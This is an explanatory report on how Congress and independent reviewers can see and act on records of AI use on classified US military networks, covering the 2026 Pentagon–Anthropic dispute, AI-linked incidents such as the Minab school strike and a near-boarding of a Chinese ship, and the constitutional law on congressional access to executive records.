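# Congressional and Ombudsman Oversight of Classified AI Deployment Records

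## What the records are, who may read them, and why reading is not stopping

Congressional and ombudsman oversight of classified AI deployment records is the review, by legislators or independent officials, of records of how a government uses artificial intelligence on its secret networks. The first publicly known deployment of a large language model on a classified US network was in late 2024. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, read text or images and write text. By May 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War under the current administration) had agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks.

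Reporters, courts and the software's vendor have ways to find out what a system did on an ordinary network, but they mostly lack them on a classified one. There, the job falls to a small number of people with security clearances and a legal claim to see the records. Whether their access makes anyone accountable depends on what they can read and what they or others can do about it afterwards.

### Classified deployments

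A classified AI deployment is the use of an AI system on a network that holds classified information. The Pentagon grades its cloud computing by "Impact Level", as defined by its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA's public *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) has four levels. Levels 2, 4 and 5 are for unclassified material of increasing sensitivity, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The guide has no Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA leaves missions above Secret, including some of the new AI deployments, to other policies.

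Level 6 systems are physically separate from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a guide for customers of one such cloud, the machines are in facilities approved for classified work and connect only to SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's version. A vendor that would normally monitor its customers' traffic from its own offices cannot do so over the internet.

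A single deployment can involve three companies as well as the agency whose staff type the questions. In the earliest case, Anthropic built the model, Claude; Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, supplied the platform through which officials used it; and Amazon's cloud division supported the hosting. DISA calls the responsible programme manager at the agency the "mission owner".

### How frontier models got there

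Anthropic and Palantir announced that arrangement in November 2024. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, it made Claude the first large language model inside classified systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In early 2026 Claude was still the only model from the four companies in classified systems.

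The terms changed on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that standard, a vendor may not forbid a use that the law allows. Defense One (2026) explained that an AI-assisted use of force therefore has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

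Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no further human input. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the boundaries of both categories were unclear, and that the military could not negotiate use by use or have Claude block an application without warning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a constitutional argument in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He said that Congress, the president and the agencies make policy, and that a company should not add its own on top. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons exception on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough to run such weapons.

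Michael's argument is strongest where Congress has passed laws, as it has at length on surveillance. According to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a March briefing by the Congressional Research Service, no statute dealt with the department's use of AI models or with their reliability. Many of the remaining limits are department policies, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the department can rewrite. Hegseth's January memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. If lawfulness is the only limit, and the department makes the first judgment of what is lawful, an outside check requires someone outside the department who can see what it did.

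The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and allowed up to six months for the transition. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, as Amodei reported in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), and went to court on 9 March.

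OpenAI had announced its own classified deal within hours of the blacklisting. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes" and includes clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons that refer to existing law and policy. OpenAI maintains that those clauses bind the contract to the law and policy in force at signing, so a later, looser rule would not loosen the contract.

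On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and a few hours later with Oracle. The Department of War's release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, covers Levels 6 and 7 and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense reported that some of the contracts were still unfinished that day, and the Pentagon gave no date for the models' availability.

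Removing Claude was slow. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In late August a court ruled that the Pentagon could not ban the company's models, as Deutscher reported in *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), but four weeks later a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

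On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the work on Maven, the Palantir system that military analysts use, had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The report came about five weeks after Hegseth's end-of-August target and 220 days after Trump's order.

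*Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (hronika.info, 2026) reports that the BBC's sources, including former military personnel and contractors, also said Claude had been in active use for data analysis only the week before. Michael's figures could be consistent with that, since a tenth of the work had yet to move, but the two accounts conflict if the analysis ran on Maven. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026), though Palantir is a contractor with an interest in that answer. A list of which model answered which request, and on what date, would probably settle the matter quickly, but nobody has published one.

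### The records and who holds them

Such a list would come from a log, the automatic record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, along with the time and the user. Logs are one kind of deployment record, which here means any stored evidence of how people used an AI system. No public document specifies who keeps which records for classified language models specifically, so the holders below are the likely ones, based on DISA's general cloud rules and the vendors' statements.

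| Record | What a reader can learn from it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Questions, answers, actions, user, time, model version | The agency; the platform company; the cloud host, in encrypted form |
| Contracts | Permitted uses, and what the vendor may refuse or monitor | The agency and the vendor |
| Test results | How a given version performed before people relied on it | The agency; the vendor, for its own tests |
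| Approvals | Who accepted which risk, and when | The agency; DISA, for the host's authorisation |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and who responded | The agency and its network defenders; the host, for its own equipment |
| Usage statistics | How much use, by whom, with what claimed effect | The Pentagon's digital and AI office |

DISA requires that mission owners be able to encrypt stored data with keys that they alone control, so a host can store the logs without being able to read them. An agency can also destroy the data by destroying the key, and DISA counts it as a benefit that the agency doesn't need the host's help to do this. This makes sense for data security, but for a reviewer it means that the only readable copy may belong to the office under review, which has the technical means to erase it.

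DISA's guide requires incident reports only for cybersecurity incidents, such as break-ins. A model identifying the wrong building is not a cybersecurity incident, so any duty to record that failure has to come from another rule.

The records a vendor holds seem to vary with the deal. OpenAI runs its own safety software on its classified deployment, including classifiers (programs that label requests and answers as allowed or forbidden), and keeps cleared staff involved. The company says this lets it check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, so it presumably sees some of the traffic, though its published terms do not cover what it stores. Anthropic may have seen much less. The senior official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic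 denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. If the official's account is right, Anthropic had no log it could check.

Summaries of these records should exist inside the department, because Hegseth ordered them. The Department of War memo requires the digital and AI office to measure usage and "mission impact", and to report progress on the main AI projects every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research. Every recipient the memo names is inside the department. There is too much raw material for anyone to read through. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, 1.3 million people wrote tens of millions of prompts in five months. The department has released no comparable count for classified use.

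### The possible readers

Congress oversees agencies mainly through committees. The defence committees write the Pentagon's rules and budget, and the Senate and House intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. The Gang of Eight, made up of the leaders of both chambers and both intelligence committees, may be the only members told of the most sensitive covert actions. Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which examines how agencies spend money and run programmes.

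Other readers work in or near the executive branch. An inspector general is a watchdog within a department or agency who reports to both its head and Congress. Civil liberties boards review how security programmes affect people's rights, and the main American one is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints or conduct and usually makes recommendations rather than issuing orders. Some other countries give such independent reviewers powers that American ones lack.

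The Congressional Research Service lists two standing duties to tell Congress about military AI, and both are narrow. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and must send them a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. A language model that helps an analyst choose targets is not such a weapon, because a person still makes the choice, so a committee could receive everything due under both provisions without learning about the model.

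### Access, stop authority and shutdown capability

An invented case helps distinguish three powers, and the technology in it is already ordinary. In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026), Gregory Allen, who helped design the military's AI policy, says that a current model can identify people in a drone photo who were not there the day before, give the range of the vehicle beside them, and recommend which aircraft or artillery should strike.

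Suppose an analyst at a regional command is using a model to look for a missile launcher. The model picks out a truck in a farmyard and identifies an aircraft within range. The analyst nominates the truck as a target, an officer approves the strike, and it destroys the truck and its load of grain. The log contains the images, the model's answer, and the analyst's name, and it shows that the analyst nominated the truck ninety seconds after the model answered.

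Five weeks later, a cleared committee staffer with access, meaning the legal and practical ability to read a record, reads that log. The staffer may find the ninety seconds and may see that the same model misidentified farm trucks as launchers eleven times that month. But the staffer cannot stop another analyst from putting the same question to the same model that afternoon.

Preventing a use of AI requires stop authority, the legal power to order that the use end or not begin. The commander has this authority within the command, the secretary of defense across the department, and the president above both. Congress as a body also has it, since it can prohibit a particular use or refuse to fund it. Individual members of Congress do not have stop authority, nor do inspectors general, who can only make recommendations.

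Shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a running system. In the example, an administrator could close the analyst's account, Palantir's engineers could disconnect the model from the platform, and the host could switch off the machines. They could all do this without knowing about the grain truck, though a contractor's engineer who acted alone would probably be in breach of contract. Whether a vendor can do anything similar inside a classified network is in dispute.

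The removal of Claude showed that an order to stop using a system may not end its use promptly. Trump gave the order in February, and the tools ran into the autumn. The plan allowed six months from the start and the department wanted replacements first, so the delay does not show that nobody could have turned Claude off in a day. The Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the overrun to Claude's presence in several systems at once. The delay reflects what the military would have lost by going without the model, and anyone who later holds a stop authority will have to weigh that loss before using it.

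### The test of accountability

From here on, accountability means a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can both judge it and impose consequences.

In the farmyard case, the log alone does not explain why ninety seconds was enough. Someone has to explain that, and must be obliged to answer the person asking, as Hegseth was when senators raised AI targeting at a hearing in April 2026. To judge the decision, a reviewer also needs records that the department did not hand-pick, enough skill to interpret them, and a standard to compare them with. "Any lawful use" is a low standard. The strike may well have been lawful, but trusting a model with eleven recent errors of the same kind may still have been careless.

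Consequences can be a reprimand, a budget cut, a new rule, a cancelled contract or an order to stop. A body that cannot order a stop can therefore hold officials to account if someone with that authority reliably acts on its findings. Without records, the authority to stop a deployment does not ensure accountability. As far as is publicly known, Trump's order against Claude arose from a dispute over contract terms, and no official had to explain any use of the model before or after it.

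## Case reports from 2026: what Congress found out about military AI

In 2026, news reports linked AI models to four incidents in which the United States decided to use force or nearly used it. The incidents were the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the air war against Iran, a Chinese ship that US forces almost boarded, and a long Oval Office session with a chatbot. Members of Congress responded with a series of letters, and nearly everything they cited about the incidents came from the press.

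### The Maduro raid

Reports in February linked Claude to the January raid, but no public account explains what officials used it for. They could have used it on Palantir's platform for tasks as different as summarising intercepted messages and checking a timetable.

The contract dispute that followed drew more attention in Congress. On 26 February, Common Cause (2026) and two other groups asked the leaders of five committees to call Hegseth to testify, to obtain documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and to require regular reports on the AI in classified systems. The reports would probably have helped most in the later cases, because the committees would have received them even if no member had thought to ask.

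In Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, a staffer said the House Armed Services Committee was tracking the dispute but had not weighed in. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that the dispute showed the need for binding rules on AI in national security. Neither Warner nor the groups urging a probe asked what Claude had done in Venezuela, nor did Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) in a July letter asking Hegseth ten questions about military AI.

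### AI in the Iran war

The bombing of Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products. Air Force Times reported that Claude was still part of Maven, where it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Pentagon's chosen limit on AI is lawfulness, so Claude was drafting the argument that each strike met that limit. Air Force Times also quotes a Washington Post figure of more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, although planners had probably chosen many of them in the preceding weeks.

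About a week into the war, NOTUS asked the two leaders of the House Armed Services Committee what they knew about the military's use of AI (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike. "My plate is full already," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information and promised to push for classified briefings.

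Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, told NOTUS that a human always decides whether to use a weapon. The Pentagon likewise says it does not want to remove human oversight of attacks. But if the chairman could not tell whether the policy was followed in practice, Wittman was probably also describing the policy, not confirmed practice. The Pentagon did not answer NOTUS's questions about AI in the strikes.

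### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. In July, senators cited reports that at least 175 people had died, about 120 of them children.

The best-supported reports about the cause point to old data. A 27 March letter published by Senator Warnock's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. It also cites reporting that the target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency was out of date. Satellite images had shown a school at the site, walled off from the neighbouring base, since at least 2016.

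In a letter of 13 July, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators summarised further details that had come out by the summer. In 2019 an analyst had reportedly noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Planners also reportedly ignored the system's warnings that the intelligence was old, for the sake of "expediency". These failures could all have happened without any AI model.

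The claims about AI are less specific. Bloomberg reported in September that the strike was partly due to the military's "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology", a phrase two House Democrats later quoted to Trump. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that the military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed the note about the school. It was unclear whether commanders had used an optional vetting step. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

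These accounts fit together if Maven drew the school from the stale database and presented it as a valid target. They also fit together if people had put the building on a list years earlier and the model only ranked it or never processed it. The log for that target would probably show which happened, and the inquiry's full report might too, but neither is public, so the claim that a model proposed the school is still an allegation.

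On 4 March Hegseth said of the strike, "All I know, all I can say, is that we're investigating that." That month Warren and 45 other senators pressed for a full investigation, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Twenty-five signatories wrote to Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, on 27 March to request a bipartisan committee investigation with a public hearing. Among other questions, they asked how the target was selected, "including any role artificial intelligence played".

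Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, had ordered the military's own inquiry, and the investigators reportedly submitted it in April. It then went to senior Pentagon leaders for review. Congress still had not received it by 13 July, according to the 25 senators who signed that day's letter. They demanded the complete inquiry, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repeat, and a briefing, all by 20 July.

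One of the 25 was Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, who would normally be among the first members to see such a document. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In September Reed signed another letter asking for an investigation of the same strike, so anything he had received by then evidently had not satisfied him.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air.

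*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's manifest to a chatbot, which reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the error look like checked work.

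Officials called off the boarding after they went back to the underlying intelligence. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

This is the only case of the year in which reading the records is known to have stopped an operation. It worked because the officials who read them were in the chain of command, or close enough to it to halt the operation within hours. No outside overseer is known to have played a part. If the officials had read the records a week later, the boarding would already have happened and they could only have explained it.

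The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command made no immediate comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Within days, Warner, Reed and Chris Coons, who leads the Democrats on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the three senators asked inspectors general to investigate both the school strike and the ship incident immediately, with unrestricted access. They blamed the department for putting speed of adoption ahead of "effective governance". IANS noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. Their letter cited public reports for both.

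### The president and Grok

On 1 October, TIME reported on a December 2025 Oval Office meeting between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok. An official who was present said Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). Trump reportedly also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. The raid followed a few weeks later. According to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation, and Trump may already have decided on it when he asked about public opinion.

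Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked Trump in a letter dated 28 October whether the reports were true (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They also told him that any prompts he, his staff or his advisers had submitted to AI chatbots for official work, along with the answers, belonged to the United States and had to be preserved by law.

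Raskin and Garcia gave three reasons for concern: Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before a military operation, unsecured chatbots could expose secrets, and a chatbot's owner could bias its advice. They cited the ship and the school as examples of error.

The two House members wanted a closed briefing by 11 November. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the topics: how the White House keeps its AI records, its contracts with vendors, how it detects breaches of its rules, its cybersecurity and access controls, and any past incidents of concern. AFP also lists limits on entering classified information. It is not clear whether the White House replied.

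The record at issue was probably created outside any classified network, because xAI agreed to put its Grok model into classified military systems only in February 2026, two months after the meeting. If Trump and Musk used the ordinary product, xAI may hold a log of the session, which would be easier to obtain than anything Claude produced inside Maven. Raskin and Garcia's legal argument would then be about who owns that log.

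### Warren's questions about the contracts

Warren had been asking about the rules for military AI since the spring. She wrote to Hegseth on 23 March about the Anthropic dispute, arguing that a standard allowing every lawful use could allow violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. She wrote again on 6 July, two months after the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, complaining that the department had answered earlier requests with "no details" beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

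The July letter's ten questions start with the contracts. Warren asked for the full terms with all eight companies, including changes proposed during negotiation, and whether the department had offered any of them terms it had refused to give Anthropic. She asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. Other questions dealt with failed and future negotiations.

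Warren also asked how the department defines "appropriate" human judgment over force, whether it uses AI without human oversight, whether AI helps choose targets, and how anyone checks the result. Several questions were about Americans' data, including the commercial location data that agencies can buy. Her last question was how the Pentagon tests competing models against each other.

Warren set a deadline of 20 July and asked for unclassified answers where practicable. According to MeriTalk, she wrote the same day to the heads of seven of the companies, asking what safeguards their agreements contained. It is not clear whether the department or the companies answered in time.

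Complete answers to Warren's questions would have been valuable, but they would have described rules and tests. Apart from the question about targeting, she asked for little that would show what output a model had given an analyst on a given day. A reviewer could read all eight contracts and still not know how the Chinese ship's cargo came to be described as nuclear components.

### Reports withdrawn, and reports drafted by AI

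Congress also relies on reports that the Pentagon must produce without being asked. In 2026, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently reviews new weapons, removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. Readers now need a department-issued access card to see them, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, according to Defense News.

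An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to build targeting material on the US Navy from public information, as Schuler reported. But withdrawing old reports does little to reduce the risk, because adversaries have had years to copy them.

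In May 2025 Hegseth had also ordered cuts to the office, citing savings, and it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for an explanation of the withdrawal by 26 August. The office must still send Congress its annual reports, so the withdrawal mostly affects outsiders who might notice what a busy committee missed. The cuts could do more damage, since a smaller office will presumably test less.

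The other change is the use of AI to write the reports. In *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, a department official named Glassman says a team used AI to draft a report for Congress and came back a week later calling it "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not identify the report. Hale (2026), in *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, reports that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were on the unclassified platform by June and that Emil Michael was encouraging its use.

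The official reason for this is speed. Congress required just over 500 reports in 2000 and more than 1,400 in 2020, and the Pentagon has long delivered them late. Many are probably routine, and a competent draft on time may serve a committee better than a late one.

But the same article points out that it is unclear how the department checks the drafts for accuracy. In the ship incident, the analyst's second use of AI made a false finding look like a normal report. A committee reading an AI-drafted report would face the same risk and would not have the underlying intelligence to check the report against.

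### Minority letters and the midterms

All the lawmakers' letters described here came from Democrats and an independent who caucuses with them, and Republicans held both chambers in 2026. A letter from the minority is only a request, and an official who ignores its deadline faces no legal penalty. Compelling an answer takes a committee subpoena, which the majority normally controls. Members of the minority can also ask questions at hearings, appeal to inspectors general and attract press attention. Wicker and Rogers had much stronger powers to get answers, but in early March Rogers was not seeking the details.

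The executive has reasons for saying little. Targeting methods are secret in any war, and the inquiry into the school strike was still under internal review in July. Michael argues on constitutional grounds that elected officials, not companies, should set the limits. That also gives Congress a role, though it leaves open how Congress can limit uses it has not seen. The administration could fairly regard some of the letters as campaign material. Raskin and Garcia released theirs five days before an election, and it includes remarks about Grok's "Hitler-friendly" output that have little to do with record-keeping.

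Democrats won the midterms on 3 November, Reuters reported that week. They will hold the House majority from January 2027, which puts Raskin and Garcia in line to chair their committees, according to Cortellessa. Smith is the senior Democrat on Armed Services. A chair decides what the committee investigates, calls hearings, and can use subpoenas to pursue questions like Warren's. The October demand now looks well timed because it asked the White House to keep records until someone could compel their release.

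The new chairs still won't be able to stop a use of AI on their own, because a ban would have to pass both chambers and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The White House can also resist a subpoena and let the dispute run for months in court. The first change will be that senior officials find it harder to avoid explaining themselves to a committee.

### What happened in closed briefings

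A public letter is poor evidence of what its signatories know. A senator who had learned about the Chinese ship in a classified briefing in May could not have mentioned the briefing in September and would have had to cite CNN instead. Members sometimes see raw material in private. After a US attack on a boat, Smith viewed video of it and described survivors clinging to the wreck. Three sources told The Intercept (2026) about briefings on the same attack to the House Intelligence Committee and both armed services committees, including how long the men had been in clear view. A briefing on Maven could have been as detailed without becoming public.

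The NOTUS interviews are stronger evidence because Rogers and Smith were describing what they themselves knew. But they were only two members of one committee, speaking in the first days of a war. The leaders of the intelligence committees may have known more, and Smith may have received the promised briefings later.

The cases are also a poor sample of how the military uses AI. CNN's report depended on four people who were willing to talk about a failure, and people are less likely to leak a case in which an analyst checked a chatbot's answer and rejected it. No one has published how often analysts use these tools, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the two or three known errors. Warner, Reed and Coons asked the inspectors general to find out whether AI-enabled targeting had produced other serious failures that the public had not heard about.

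## What the law lets Congress see

When senators asked Hegseth for the inquiry into the Minab strike, neither side could cite a Supreme Court ruling on whether he had to hand it over. The Constitution does not mention classified information, congressional investigations or executive privilege, a president's claimed right to keep some official information confidential. Each branch infers its rights from broader powers, and the two branches have usually negotiated instead of going to court. Congress has also passed laws that require agencies to report certain activities, and these laws give the intelligence committees a better claim to AI logs than the committees that oversee the Pentagon have.

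### Two claims to the same records

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to pass laws, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Congress can't do any of this sensibly without information, so the Supreme Court has recognised an implied power to investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Breaking the Logjam Part 3*, that power extends to any subject on which Congress could legislate. Congress could clearly legislate on AI targeting, so it can also investigate it.

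The Supreme Court requires congressional investigations to have a legislative purpose and does not let committees do the work of prosecutors. A committee has a strong claim to a year of logs if it wants to learn how often a model misidentifies buildings, but a weaker claim to the same logs if it wants to prove that one analyst committed a crime.

The president's claim to control classified information begins with Article II, which makes the president commander in chief. Presidents have set the rules for classifying information by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information*. They also claim executive privilege. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court found that the privilege has a constitutional basis but is not absolute, as law professor Kate Shaw explained in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.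 That case was about a prosecutor's subpoena, so it did not settle what Congress can get.

Jennifer Mascott, testifying to the same committee, said the executive branch claims five categories of privilege. Lawyers usually list them as presidential communications, internal deliberations, legal advice, law enforcement files, and military or diplomatic secrets. The Pentagon would probably claim military secrecy for a targeting log. It might also claim the privilege for internal deliberations, since an analyst's questions to a model come before a decision. The usual reason for protecting deliberations is that advisers speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read their advice. That reason could apply to the analyst's questions, but it is a poor reason to withhold the model's answers.

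Trump's reported session with Grok is a harder case. He could claim the presidential communications privilege, but that privilege developed around human advisers, and the chatbot's owner was present.

### What Egan decided

Executive officials often rely on the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident nuclear submarine base in Washington state, citing a criminal record, two convictions missing from the job application, and past drinking problems. Egan therefore lost the job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board had no statutory power to review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

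Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in passing that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from the commander-in-chief role and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". The executive branch has since used the passage against Congress. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, cites Justice Department letters to the chairs of two committees and to the Speaker of the House.

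Louis Fisher, then a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, thinks these officials misread the case. The Justice Department itself had called the issue "one of statutory construction" in its brief. Fisher argues that a president's power to act without a statute does not include the power to act against one. Blackmun also wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher worked for Congress and was hardly neutral about its powers, but his reading of the holding fits the opinion.

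The passage is still useful to a president. By 2009 more than 180 reported decisions had referred to the case, and some relied on its broader language. Officials who already hold the records can also keep withholding them during a long dispute without winning in court, if they have a respectable argument for refusing.

*Egan* left open whether Congress can order the executive to share secrets with it. A president could argue that some information, such as tonight's targets, is so closely tied to military command that no statute can compel its release. Congress could reply that its members, unlike job applicants, have their own constitutional duties over the military. Congress would have a stronger case for seeing the log of a strike from six months ago, because reading it would not interfere with anyone's command of an operation.

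Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, urged a House subcommittee in June to establish the classification system by statute. If Congress did that and gave itself access in the same law, it could say that it had "specifically provided otherwise". A president might still claim the law was unconstitutional.

### Bargaining over secret records

The closest precedent for a fight over AI logs is a 1976 dispute over wiretap records. That June, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked the company for lines to carry tapped calls. The subcommittee wanted to know whether the executive branch was abusing warrantless national security wiretaps. President Ford told AT&T to refuse, but the company thought it had to comply with the subpoena, so the Justice Department sued to stop it.

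The two sides had come close to a deal, according to the D.C. Circuit's *U.S. v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1977). The White House was willing to provide the memos behind the wiretaps, with general descriptions in place of anything that identified the targets. The subcommittee would probably have learned more from these than from the letters. The talks stalled over who would check the editing. The subcommittee wanted its staff to compare a sample with the originals and take notes, but the White House objected that House rules gave every member access to such notes. It offered to let the chairman check the sample alone. Finally, it offered to have the attorney general do the checking, with an appeal to Ford, but the subcommittee would then have had to trust the people it was investigating.

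Judge Harold Leventhal called the case a "portentous clash" in the first of two opinions, and the court sent the parties back to negotiate. A year later they had narrowed their differences but not resolved them. In the second opinion, eighteen months after the subpoena, the court designed its own procedure and again declined to uphold either side's claim to absolute authority, reasoning that the Constitution expects both branches to look for an accommodation.

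A similar arrangement for AI would give a committee edited logs plus a sample of originals chosen by its own staff. The sample matters because an edited log can be accurate but leave out important details. For example, an edited log of the Chinese ship incident might show only that an analyst used AI to assess a cargo manifest, which is true and sounds harmless. Only the original would show how the chatbot interpreted the intercepts.

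AT&T also shows why it matters who holds the record. Usually Congress has to sue a reluctant official, but here a private company was ready to comply and the executive had to go to court to stop it. A committee could try the same approach with an AI vendor. It might get little from a cloud host that stores only encrypted logs, and more from OpenAI, which runs its own safety software on its classified deployment. The approach could still fail, since the trial judge granted the injunction against AT&T.

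Most disputes between Congress and the executive branch over access to information end before a judge rules. An older count in the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Claims of Executive Privilege* found only four such court cases, two of them decided on the merits. The service's *Executive Privilege and Presidential Communications* attributes this to compromises in which both sides give up absolute claims. The Office of Senator Whitehouse, a Democrat, argues that this process has broken down in recent years. The unanswered letters of 2026 are weak evidence for that, because they came from the minority, which had no subpoena to bargain with.

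### Whether Mazars applies to official logs

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020) made it harder for Congress to get a president's personal papers. Three House committees had subpoenaed Trump's accountants and banks for financial records. The Court voted seven to two to send the cases back because the lower courts had treated the subpoenas too much like ordinary ones. It told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden the president.

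Unlike those papers, a targeting log is an official record that a subordinate created, and the executive would probably claim privilege over it. Trump made no such claim over the bank records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Mazars*, earlier cases on legislative purpose had generally involved private parties or lower-ranking officials. The older, easier test from those cases should therefore govern a log from a regional command, though a president could still argue that *Mazars* applies by analogy.

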